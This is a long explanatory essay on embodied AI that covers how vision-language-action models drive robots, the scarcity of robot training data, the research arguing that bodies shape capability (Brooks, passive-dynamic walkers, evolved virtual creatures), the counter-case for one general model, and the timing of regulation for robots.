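# How physical embodiment shapes AI capabilities and how long there is to set rules for robots

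## How AI-driven robots work and what it means to constrain them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a four-legged machine, a drone or a humanoid. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it at the intersection of classical industrial robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents such as chatbots, which can plan and reason but have no bodies. They concede that the term is partly marketing, since roboticists worked on these problems for decades before it caught on. Recently, though, engineers have connected large neural networks, trained on text and pictures from the internet, to robot motors.

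These machines raise two questions. One is whether a robot's body and its experience of moving determine what it can do, in ways nobody could foresee from the AI model alone. The other is how long societies have to set limits on robots before designs, supply chains and habits of use become hard to change. The first answer affects the second because it determines when regulators can test. They could test the model once, before anyone built the robot, if the model were enough to predict the robot's abilities, but some testing has to wait until the robot is built if the body changes what the model can do.

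### From an instruction to a movement

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration that Google DeepMind showed in July 2026, in which Apollo 2, a humanoid from the company Apptronik, was asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and set the can down in the bin.

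To do this, a robot needs data on where the cup is and where its own limbs are. Cameras locate the cup, and sensors in the joints track the limbs. Engineers call this tracking proprioception, after the human sense that lets people touch their nose with their eyes shut. Some robots also have touch sensors. *Introducing Helix 02*, which describes the humanoid maker Figure's control system, lists head cameras, palm cameras for when the hand blocks the view, and fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams.

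The images and the instruction go to a reasoning model, a large language model that also accepts pictures or video. It breaks the instruction into steps: walk to the table, grasp the cup, walk to the shelf, put the cup down. Google's version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, relies on a separate model for movement, which developers register as a "tool" and the reasoning model calls much as a chatbot calls a web search (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The reasoning model also processes live video to estimate progress on each step, so that the robot can retry a failed grasp without starting over. These estimates are still rough. When Google tested the model on sorting video frames into five bands of progress, it picked the right band 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

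The movement model is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces VLAs to RT-2, a 2023 system. Its developers took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots, with each movement written as a string of text tokens. The network could then output movements the same way it output words.

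In the survey's notation, slightly simplified, a VLA computes π(A | o), the probability of a list of actions A given an observation o. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings at a given moment. The list contains the next H actions, each of which might be a new position for the gripper or a new angle for every joint.

Small errors compound when the model chooses every action separately, and committing to a short list of actions reduces this. A list also keeps the robot moving between the model's outputs. Large VLAs produce output only a few times a second, while smooth motion needs new commands tens of times a second, so the robot works through one list while the model computes the next. If the new list starts from a different plan, the arm jerks when it switches lists. A method called real-time chunking prevents this by keeping fixed the actions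 the robot will carry out while the model computes the new list, and fitting the rest of that list to them.

An arm on a table needs little more than the VLA and a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, to drive the gripper to the position the VLA outputs. A humanoid also has to stay on its feet, and the two jobs interfere with each other because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Figure handles this with three layers that run at different speeds. "System 2" slowly interprets the scene and the language. "System 1" sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. "System 0" reads the state of the joints and the motion of the body 1,000 times a second and sends the motors commands that meet those targets while keeping the robot upright.

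System 0 has only 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company filmed a robot using this system to unload and reload a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, so the film is evidence that the design can work but little evidence of how often it does.

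SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a pair of models, planner and VLA, as common in humanoids, but some VLAs are single networks that go from image to action with no separate planner. Some layers can also run outside the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google released in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Google also offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, for places with no reliable connection.

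### The main types of body

Roboticists use "embodiment" to mean the combination of shape, joints, motors, sensors and low-level control through which a system acts. Two humanoids that look identical but run different balance software are therefore different embodiments.

The simplest bodies in current VLA research are single arms and pairs of arms on a fixed base. An arm on wheels is called a mobile manipulator. Four-legged robots, wheeled robots and drones are mostly for getting around, although some can also handle objects. Hansen and Xu describe a demonstration in which Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, fetches a snack. Humanoids are the hardest of these bodies to coordinate because they combine legs, a torso, arms and hands.

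One rough measure of that difficulty is the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a robot's joints can move. A basic two-fingered gripper has one, since it only opens and closes. The five-fingered hand that Google used on Apollo 2 has 22, not counting the arm. More joints allow more kinds of grasp, but they also create more ways for the controller to make a mistake.

A walking humanoid is dynamically stable, which means it needs power and active control to stay upright. Cutting the power stops a factory arm, but it makes a humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone.

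### Training, and why robot data are scarce

A VLA starts with a good deal of knowledge about the world because its underlying network has already learned from the web. It can pick out a cup in a picture, but it can't yet connect the picture to the robot's motors. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, separates data that includes recorded actions from data that doesn't. Captioned photographs and ordinary video mainly teach a model what is in a scene and what could be done with it, so it also needs examples with recorded actions to learn how to move.

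The most direct way to get such examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. The work is slow and takes skill, and a trainer may fold the same towel over and over. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a current vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of came to about one year, and even the 20,000 hours used to train one 2026 model come to little more than two. AI companies could collect text that people had already put on the internet for their own reasons, but hardly anyone had been recording motor commands.

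Human video is an abundant but imprecise substitute for robot recordings. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. But a flat image does not give the exact path of a finger in three dimensions, and software that tries to recover the path makes errors too large for delicate work. Some researchers instead train a network to compress whatever changes between one frame and the next into a short code. They then train a model to predict these codes from large amounts of video, and use a much smaller set of robot recordings to train a decoder that turns the codes into real movements.

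Simulation is cheaper still, and it works well for walking. Figure trained its balance layer entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 virtual environments at once and randomly varying the physical conditions so that the result would carry over to real machines. Goldberg accepts simulation for walking and flying but calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. A gripper's contact with a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure well, and an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop the glass. Google's latest work has weakened that objection somewhat. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the company built precise digital copies of filmed scenes for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and generated thousands of simulated trials in them. It still combined these with real demonstrations, so simulation has not replaced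 the human trainers.

Reinforcement learning lets a system improve by trial and error against a score. Figure used it in simulation, rewarding the balance layer for reproducing recorded human motion. It can also work on real robots. In a method called RECAP, one network learns to estimate how well a task is going, and engineers use its estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The VLA then trains on the actions and their labels, so it can learn from the robot's own failures instead of learning to repeat them, as it would if it imitated every recording.

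### Moravec's paradox

The gap between AI's ability to think and its ability to move is much older than VLAs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others said much the same in the 1980s, and the observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

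Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining sight, balance and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills now work so smoothly that people don't notice them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Humans find it hard because they are new to it, but it may not be hard in itself. If skills that have been evolving for longer are harder to copy, engineers should expect the most trouble with the skills that seem effortless.

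It is unclear how much this explains. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, and does little to predict which will turn out easy. The shortage of data also suggests a more mundane explanation, that reasoning came first because people had written so much of it down. The pattern itself was still visible in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, robots running Gemini Robotics 2 were slow, and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

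### What counts as a constraint

A constraint on robots is any binding or widely followed limit on how people build, sell or use them. The main kinds differ in what they act on:

- A technical standard sets out how to design or test a machine. ISO 10218, for instance, covers the safety of industrial robots. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer insists on them.
- A product-safety law keeps a machine off the market until it meets set requirements, as the EU's Machinery Regulation does.
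- Liability rules settle who pays when something goes wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 puts legal responsibility on a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, while a car drives itself.
- Registration ties each machine to an identity that the authorities can trace. The US rule that drones must broadcast their identity and location in flight comes close to this.
- An export control limits which countries may buy a technology. The best-known recent case concerns a component: in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.
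- A ban on a use leaves the machine legal and forbids something that people might do with it. The EU's AI Act prohibits the untargeted collection of facial images, which matters for any robot that carries cameras through public places.

The cost of each of these depends on when it is imposed. Suppose a government required every humanoid to be able to lower itself safely to the floor when its power fails. While the robots are still prototypes, manufacturers could comply by changing the design. Once several hundred thousand are at work, the same rule would require recalls and new tooling at the suppliers, and every business that has arranged its workspace around the existing model would oppose it. Lock-in is the point at which installed robots, supply chains or interests make a design or a use expensive to change. The window is the period before lock-in, when a constraint can still be imposed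 at modest cost.

Acting early has its own difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to decide how to control it. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is established and hard to change. How serious this problem is for robots depends partly on how much people can learn about them in advance, from the model or from a few early machines.

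Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, discusses the Collingridge dilemma alongside the pacing problem, the growing gap between fast technical change and the slower adaptation of laws and institutions. The pacing problem can occur without the dilemma, since a legislature might know exactly what rule it wants and still need years to pass it. Liu's own term, governance lag, refers to the delay between a measurable change in how robots are deployed and an institutional response able to deal with the consequences. A new enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review, or money that reaches the people affected counts as such a response, but a public statement or preliminary consultation does not.

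## The case that the body shapes what a machine can do

Some AI researchers have held for about forty years that a machine's abilities depend on its body. The best-known early advocate of this view was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a recent post in which Brooks remarks that the term "embodied AI" is having its moment in the sun. His original argument is much older than VLAs, and it criticized how most AI researchers worked at the time.

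### Brooks and the robots that did not plan

Early mobile robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart, which Moravec worked on at Stanford, turned their sensor readings into a map of the room and searched it for a route before they moved. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, complained that they were painfully slow, even in rooms that engineers had simplified for them. The map could also go out of date. When the shadows moved with the sun, the Cart lost track of where it was.

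Brooks blamed the theory behind these machines. Most AI researchers assumed that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, so a program could reason about "box" and "above" without any contact with boxes. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which says that to build an intelligent system, engineers have to connect its internal representations to the physical world through sensors and motors. He thought most of the symbols would then be unnecessary. For example, a robot that can look at a room again has little use for a detailed map of it.

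Brooks's group at MIT built robots to test the idea. One, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. It ran many small programs at once, which each connected certain sensors to certain movements and exchanged no messages. One program found cans with a laser and drove the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm's programs monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed Herbert a can, the arm pulled back with it as usual. Brooks noted that Herbert looked as if it was planning paths and building maps, although it did neither. Another robot, the six-legged Genghis, weighed one kilogram and walked over rough ground without a central program coordinating its legs.

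Brooks used evolution to support the larger claim. He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to about 550 million and writing to less than 5,000. He concluded that language and reason must be fairly simple to add once an animal can move around and react to its surroundings. Moravec had already used much the same reasoning to explain why robots are clumsy. Brooks based his research plan on it, intending to start with something like an insect and work upwards.

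Brooks also considered the objection that symbols may have been the breakthrough that sped up evolution, in which case AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the insects. He answered that robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his did. That answer was fair in 1990 but is weaker now, because language models started from text, a huge store of symbols, and made a lot of progress without going through the insect stage.

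In 1991 Brooks gave two more reasons why bodies matter. The practical reason is that a researcher can claim in a paper that a simulated camera is realistic enough, but testing a robot in a real room soon exposes the mistake. In his experience, the puzzles that worried AI researchers rarely came up on real robots, while seeing and moving, which they had taken for granted, became major obstacles. The philosophical reason is that symbols need contact with the world to have meaning. For an agent without such contact, he wrote, "Everything is random symbols." A program can define a symbol using other symbols, but the definitions have to end somewhere, and Brooks thought that only contact with the world could end them.

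Brooks meant this to be a complete account of intelligence. He denied suggestions that he was exaggerating to win converts and privately expected a mixture of methods to succeed. He criticised robots with a symbolic planner on top of a fast reactive layer, and thought this design would only briefly postpone the problems caused by the planner's limitations. So far engineers have chosen layered control systems anyway, as in Google's and Figure's humanoids. The planners in these humanoids learned from data instead of following hand-written logic, but their design is still much closer to the one Brooks criticised than to Herbert.

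### Letting the body do the work

Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, developed the idea into a set of design principles. They argue that the body both limits the kinds of thoughts we can have and makes them possible. They reject three assumptions that seem obvious to most people: that a fast-running robot needs fast electronics, that a robot must recognise objects to collect them, and that an insect needs a central program in its brain to coordinate its six legs.

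One of their principles is "cheap design", which Pfeifer and Gomez summarise as keeping the robot simple by exploiting its surroundings and its interaction with them. Another is "ecological balance". As Clark (2008) quotes it, an agent's sensors, motors and nervous system should match in complexity for a given environment, and the work should be shared between its shape, materials, control system and surroundings. If that is right, a much better controller may achieve little on a robot with crude hands and few sensors.

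A soft fingertip can do part of a controller's work. It deforms to fit a cup's surface when it presses against it, so the grip holds even if the controller's estimate of the cup's position is slightly off. With a hard metal fingertip, the software has to correct the error. Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" for work that a body's mechanics do in place of a controller. The word "computation" is a stretch, since a fingertip doesn't calculate anything in the ordinary sense, but engineers can measure how much software, sensing and energy a body saves. The clearest measurements come from walking machines.

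### Walking machines without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walked down a ramp with no motor, sensor or computer. The engineer Tad McGeer was inspired by a toy that waddles down a ramp by itself, and he explained the machine by starting from a wagon wheel and changing it in stages.

A wheel without a rim rolls on the ends of its spokes and loses some speed each time a new spoke hits the ground. On level ground, its speed after each impact is η times its speed after the previous one, where η is a number below 1 that depends on the angle between the spokes and how the weight is distributed, so the wheel slows to a halt. On a gentle downhill slope, gravity adds a fixed amount of energy at each step, while the impact removes more energy the faster the wheel is turning. A wheel that is going too fast therefore slows down, and one that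 is going slightly too slowly speeds up. A small error in speed is multiplied by about η² at each step, so the wheel holds a steady speed without anything to control it.

The next model has a rim again but only two spokes, each with its own piece of rim as a curved foot, joined by a hinge at the hip. One leg rolls along the ground while the other swings forward as a pendulum. If the stride length suits the speed, the swinging leg lands just as the other foot reaches the end of its rim, and the rolling continues on the new foot. The swing takes about two thirds of the leg's natural pendulum period, however long the step is. Gravity and the weight of the leg therefore set the rhythm of the walk, which a conventional robot has to time in software.

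McGeer then built a machine along these lines and started it by hand at the top of a ramp. It settled into a steady walk after a few steps. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 metres per second, and he calculated that an error in its speed would shrink to 70% of its size with each step, so about 3% of it would remain after ten steps.

Engineers compare the energy use of walking machines by dividing the energy used by the weight moved and the distance covered. The result, called the cost of transport, has no units. For a machine powered only by its descent, it equals the slope, which was 0.025 for McGeer's walker. McGeer remarked that this would be terrible for a car but was very good compared with other vehicles for rough ground. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) described a more humanlike version. It weighed 4.8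 kilograms and walked down a slope of 3.1 degrees at 0.51 metres per second, using 1.3 watts from gravity, for a cost of transport of about 0.054.

None of these machines could walk on level ground. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots that could, using small power sources instead of a slope. The Cornell University robot had a freely swinging hip, latches that locked the knees, and a small motor that loaded a spring to push off from the ankle. Its control program was 68 lines long and received about 20 bits of information per step. The robot weighed 12.7 kilograms and used 11 watts, for a cost of transport of 0.2. Machine Design's *They walk like men* put its efficiency on a par with a human's. The magazine contrasted it with Asimo, Honda's humanoid of the time, which used high-precision motors to control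 the angle of every joint at every moment.

The other two robots complicate the energy case. The one from Delft, in the Netherlands, ran on compressed gas. Its cost of transport was 0.08 counting only the mechanical work of its artificial muscles, but 5.3 counting the energy available in the gas, most of which was wasted when the pressure was reduced. The MIT robot weighed 2.75 kilograms and carried a 700-megahertz computer, and its total cost of transport was 10.5. So a well-designed body greatly reduces the work of walking, but the whole machine is efficient only if its computer and power supply are efficient too.

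The MIT robot's engineers first shaped its feet and body so that it could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked. They then added motors and a learning program, which started with no knowledge of walking and taught the robot to walk on level ground within a few minutes. All the learning took place on the real machine. The program had little left to learn because the body's design already produced most of the walking motion.

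These bodies were also highly specialized. Collins and colleagues write that the Cornell robot could only walk forwards. Even when it was best tuned, only about 30% of launches succeeded, and uneven ground could make it fall. Figure's balance layer is a far more elaborate program, but it also lets the robot bend, reach and carry dishes. A body that solves one task mechanically can greatly reduce the control needed for that task, but it may not help with others.

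### The kittens in the carousel

Walking machines show what a body's mechanics can do, but not whether a learner also needs the experience of moving itself around. The classic evidence on that question is an experiment on kittens by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, reported in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963).

The researchers raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Then, for three hours a day, each pair went into a carousel inside a striped drum. One kitten walked in a harness. The other sat in a basket on the opposite side, and a linkage moved the basket to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw nearly the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

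After about 30 hours in the carousel, the active kittens behaved normally. They blinked at approaching objects, stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The passive kittens did none of this reliably. Kittens apparently needed to connect what they saw with what their legs were doing, as well as see the world move.

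The study was small, and all its tests required the kitten to do something. A passive kitten that walked out over the drop may have seen it well but not learned to use sight to guide its feet. The passive kittens also caught up within days once they could run around in a lit room. The experiment is good evidence that self-produced movement helps link vision to action in cats at a certain age. It is much weaker evidence about perception in general, and no evidence about reasoning.

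Robot training offers a loose parallel. A network that learns from videos of people cooking is rather like the passive kitten, and the small set of robot recordings that developers add afterwards plays much the same role as the kittens' few days of walking.

### Bodies that evolved to learn

If bodies matter for learning, some should be better for it than others. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*. They let thousands of virtual creatures evolve, then checked which bodies made new tasks easier to learn.

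Each creature had a ball for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. The limbs had to be symmetrical from left to right, but even so the rules allowed for about 10¹⁸ different bodies. Evolution and learning worked together as follows:

1. The researchers generated 576 random bodies. Each got a neural network as its controller, and the network learned by trial and error over 5 million interactions with the environment.
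2. The creature's average reward at the end of its training counted as its fitness.
3. The program repeatedly picked four creatures at random and copied the fittest, with a small change to the body, such as an extra pair of limbs, a longer leg or a more flexible joint.
4. The offspring started with a fresh, untrained network. It inherited its parent's body and nothing that the parent had learned.
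5. The oldest creature left the population, and the cycle continued for about ten generations, or 4,000 bodies.

The researchers carried out three runs in each of three environments, and one run took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. In the easiest environment, the creatures only had to cross flat ground. In the second they had to cross hills, steps and rubble, and in the hardest they also had to push a box to a target over the same kind of ground. Many flat-ground creatures moved by falling forwards or crawling like lizards, while rough ground favoured longer, lower bodies with extra support at the front. The box-pushers developed forward-reaching arms that looked like pincers.

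To find out whether any of these bodies were better in general, the researchers trained the ten best from each environment on eight new tasks, including patrolling between points, climbing a slope, escaping from a hilly area, pushing a box uphill and moving a ball. Each body learned each task five times with a new controller, so differences in the results had to come from the bodies.

The bodies that evolved pushing a box beat the flat-ground bodies on seven of the eight tasks. The bodies that evolved on rough ground without the box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but did about equally well on the two that involved moving objects. Both groups' advantage grew when training was limited to 1 million interactions instead of 5 million, which suggests that their bodies sped up learning as well as raising the final score.

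Learning also got faster as the creatures evolved. Within ten generations, the best lineages needed half as much time to reach a fixed level of fitness. In one flat-ground lineage, the eighth-generation creature reached the first-generation creature's final score in a fifth of the time and ended up with twice the score. Learning speed improved even though the program selected only for performance at the end of training. The effect resembles one that the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed over a century ago, in which behaviour that early generations have to learn gradually becomes innate. Here, creatures could inherit only a body that made the behaviour easier to learn.

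Gupta and colleagues think the reason is much the same as with the passive walkers. Over the generations, the creatures became more stable with their motors off and used less energy per unit of body mass, though nobody had selected for either. Those that used less energy also tended to learn faster and perform better. This correlation doesn't prove that efficiency caused the faster learning, but the explanation is plausible, because a body that tends to stay upright leaves the controller with fewer mistakes to correct.

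A later experiment also suggests that a robot's body affects how much it gains from learning. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* measured how much robots improved through learning over generations of evolution. In a control experiment, every new robot got a random body but kept its inherited controller. The improvement from learning still grew over the generations, but more slowly than when the bodies evolved too, so better bodies explain part of the gain but not all of it.

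It is harder to judge how far this carries over to real robots. Gupta's study used only simulated creatures, which were much simpler than a humanoid and did no delicate handling of objects. The harder environments also did not produce bodies that were better at everything, since rough ground alone gave no advantage with boxes and balls. Every controller started from zero, unlike a VLA, so a VLA has less to learn from its body.

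### A weak claim and a strong one

Supporters of embodiment often move between a weak claim, that bodies change which tasks are easy, and a strong claim, that thought itself needs a body. The two claims need different evidence. According to Behme's review, also titled *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard hold the strong claim, since they treat a body as a prerequisite for any kind of intelligence. Brooks's remark about random symbols commits him to something similar.

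The experiments support the weak claim very well. McGeer's machine walked with no controller, and Gupta's creatures learned at different speeds when only their bodies differed. Neither result bears on the strong claim, because walking downhill involves no thinking and pushing boxes is not much closer to it. The kitten experiment comes nearest, but what the kittens lacked was the ability to guide their paws by sight.

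The best evidence on the strong claim comes from software and mostly counts against it. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that researchers could study complete agents in them without the cost of building robots. Today's software agents work in such environments. Brooks recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing considered whether a thinking machine would need a body. Turing thought that learning languages depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible, so he recommended games and codebreaking instead. Chatbots have since learned languages mainly from text.

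Defenders of the strong claim have two replies. The first is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models get their grounding from us. This is probably true, but it means a model doesn't need a body of its own. The second is that a chatbot can use words fluently without meaning anything by them. That claim is about meaning, so no test of ability could settle it. Behme argues that a body can't be enough to explain human intelligence, because every animal has one, yet only humans have developed complex language. She adds that Pfeifer and Bongard themselves say their theory needs more research.

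A weaker version of the strong claim could still be true. Perhaps a machine can reason about contracts without a body, but needs data from hands that have squeezed a wet glass to know how hard to squeeze one. The shortage of robot data is consistent with this version, but doesn't show whether each robot has to gather the data with its own hands.

### From interaction to unpredictability

The case for testing whole robots needs only the weak claim and one further step. Brooks argued that a system's intelligence can't be located in any one part, because it comes from many components interacting with each other and with the world. If he is right, testing any one component will miss some of what the whole system can do.

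The embodiment view is that a robot's controller, body and surroundings interact, so a controller that excels on one body may fail on another. If each part instead added a fixed amount to performance, regulators could measure each one once and add up the results, and the better of two controllers would be better on every body. For example, the builders of the Cornell robot tried several foot shapes and stiffnesses, and only one of them led to successful walking. Reading the robot's 68 lines of code would not have revealed which one. Similarly, no line of Herbert's program was about accepting a can from a person.

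The argument shows only that one part is not enough to predict what a robot can do. Someone might still predict this from all the parts together. McGeer nearly did. He measured the weight distribution of his machine's legs and calculated how long each step should take. The real steps took slightly longer. The results agreed reasonably well when he assumed a small amount of rolling friction, equivalent to a pull of 25 grams at the hip, but he had no independent way to measure that friction. He could calculate most of the answer in advance, but he needed the finished machine to estimate the friction.

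Robots that handle objects are harder to predict than a walker on a ramp because the outcome depends on contact and friction, which simulations get wrong, as Goldberg pointed out. That is a good reason to test a model on the actual robot, in surroundings like those where people will use it. A manufacturer can run these tests on a prototype, so they need not come too late.

Tests of language models on robots show how large the effect is more directly than any of these older experiments can. In Gupta's study the body had the largest possible influence on learning, because the controllers had nothing else to learn from. Changing the body might make much less difference to a model that has already learned from the web and from many other robots.

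## The case that one general model can run any body

Several large developers are betting that the body will matter much less once a model has learned enough. The Next Web quotes Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, on the goal of building "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". Google DeepMind's product page advertises *Gemini Robotics 2* as a single model for everything from pairs of arms to full humanoids.

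Supporters of this view argue that a general model would already have learned about objects, instructions and movement, so it would only need to learn the particulars of each new body. Similarly, someone who has driven a car for years needs only a few minutes to get used to a van, because most of what they know about driving applies to both. Supporters can still accept that a gripper can do less than a hand. They also argue that learned methods have usually outperformed hand-designed ones in AI, that the web already holds much of the knowledge a robot needs, and that thinking doesn't depend on having senses.

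### Learning instead of design

The best-known statement of the first argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. Chess researchers spent years encoding what people understand about the game, but the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

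Sutton thinks the pattern repeats because built-in knowledge always helps at first, but then progress levels off and someone does better with more search and learning. He advises researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things itself.

Sutton's essay doesn't discuss robots, but his argument extends easily to them. Roboticists traditionally write equations for each arm, using the lengths of its links and the limits of its joints, and tune a controller to match. By his reasoning, learning will eventually outperform this approach too, and a model trained on enough different bodies should be able to work out what a new one can do. Figure's learned balance layer is consistent with this, although it only had to balance Figure's own humanoid.

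A week after Sutton's essay, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had moved to designing networks and preparing their training data. People had designed the networks that were then best at labelling images to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this from scratch would have multiplied the computation needed. People also chose and labelled the training data, which Brooks considered another way of building knowledge in. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including energy. Self-driving cars at the time used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

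Brooks is right that design hasn't disappeared. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects a general model with 552 billion parameters to robots, but it still uses separate small networks for each type of body to read its joints and produce its movements. This is a small concession, because people design only the layout of those networks, which learn the rest from data.

A shortage of data is a bigger problem for the argument. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because a computer can represent the rules of Go exactly, so more computing power means more experience. Robots can practise walking in simulation in much the same way, but simulated practice is less reliable for handling objects, so Sutton's argument is weaker there. Better simulations or much more robot data would solve this problem, but we can't tell from the history of chess and Go how soon to expect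 either.

Sutton's lesson is also about software, and no amount of learning would give another robot the legs that let McGeer's machine walk without a controller. At most, his argument implies that a model can learn to cope with the differences between bodies.

### What a robot inherits from the web

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table but leave their coffee. The robot has to recognise a mug, connect it with coffee, and interpret "clear" as taking the dishes away rather than pushing them onto the floor. A model can learn all of this without a body, because people have already described, photographed and filmed it.

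VLAs get this knowledge from a vision-language model. Its vision encoder turns each image into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, and its language model processes these together with the words of the instruction. Training on captioned images links the appearance of a mug with what people have written about mugs. Developers then have to connect the model to the robot's motors.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one of the simplest methods. They added an input, called an "action query", after the image and the instruction. The model processes all three together, so its output vector for the query can carry information from the image and the instruction. A small new network turns that vector into a list of movements. The additions are less than 1% of the parameters. The researchers then trained the whole model, including the new parts, on recordings of robots.

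Other developers add a larger network for movement. According to the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), a VLA called π0 combines a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 300 million. Yu and colleagues left their 552-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained only the action network, using a method called flow matching. In each training step, the computer takes a demonstrated list of actions A and mixes it with random noise ε:

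A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The action network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Its inputs are the noisy list, the joint readings and the vectors that the large model computes from the images and the instruction. To move the robot, the action network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in four steps. It uses the large model's vectors at every step, which is how knowledge from the web affects the movement.

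Pretraining clearly matters, since performance collapsed on two of their benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues trained VLAs without a pretrained model. But when they compared nine vision-language models in three simulated environments, a better general model did not reliably make a better robot. In one environment, the models that were better at answering questions about images were also better at the robot tasks. The other two showed no apparent correlation, and in one of these the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat a model with 31 billion by 60% to 45%. Extra training on questions about pointing or judging distances made the models better at those questions but no better at controlling a robot.

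The weak point was the vision encoder. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, one model completed an average of 2.8 tasks in a row out of five, down from 4.1. To test whether the encoder just needed to get used to simulated images, they gave a model extra training in predicting robot actions from real photographs. This raised its later success rate from 28% to 46%, but only if the encoder could change during the extra training. So the visual features that help a model describe a scene are apparently different from those that help it move a hand. For example, a model can describe a mug beside a plate without locating the mug's handle, but a robot has to locate the handle to pick the mug up. All these tests took place in simulation, with a single low-resolution image and no joint readings, so they may exaggerate the problem.

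Robot training can also damage what the model learned in pretraining. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) proposes keeping the original vision encoder's features alongside those of the retrained one, and mixing ordinary vision-language data into the robot training.

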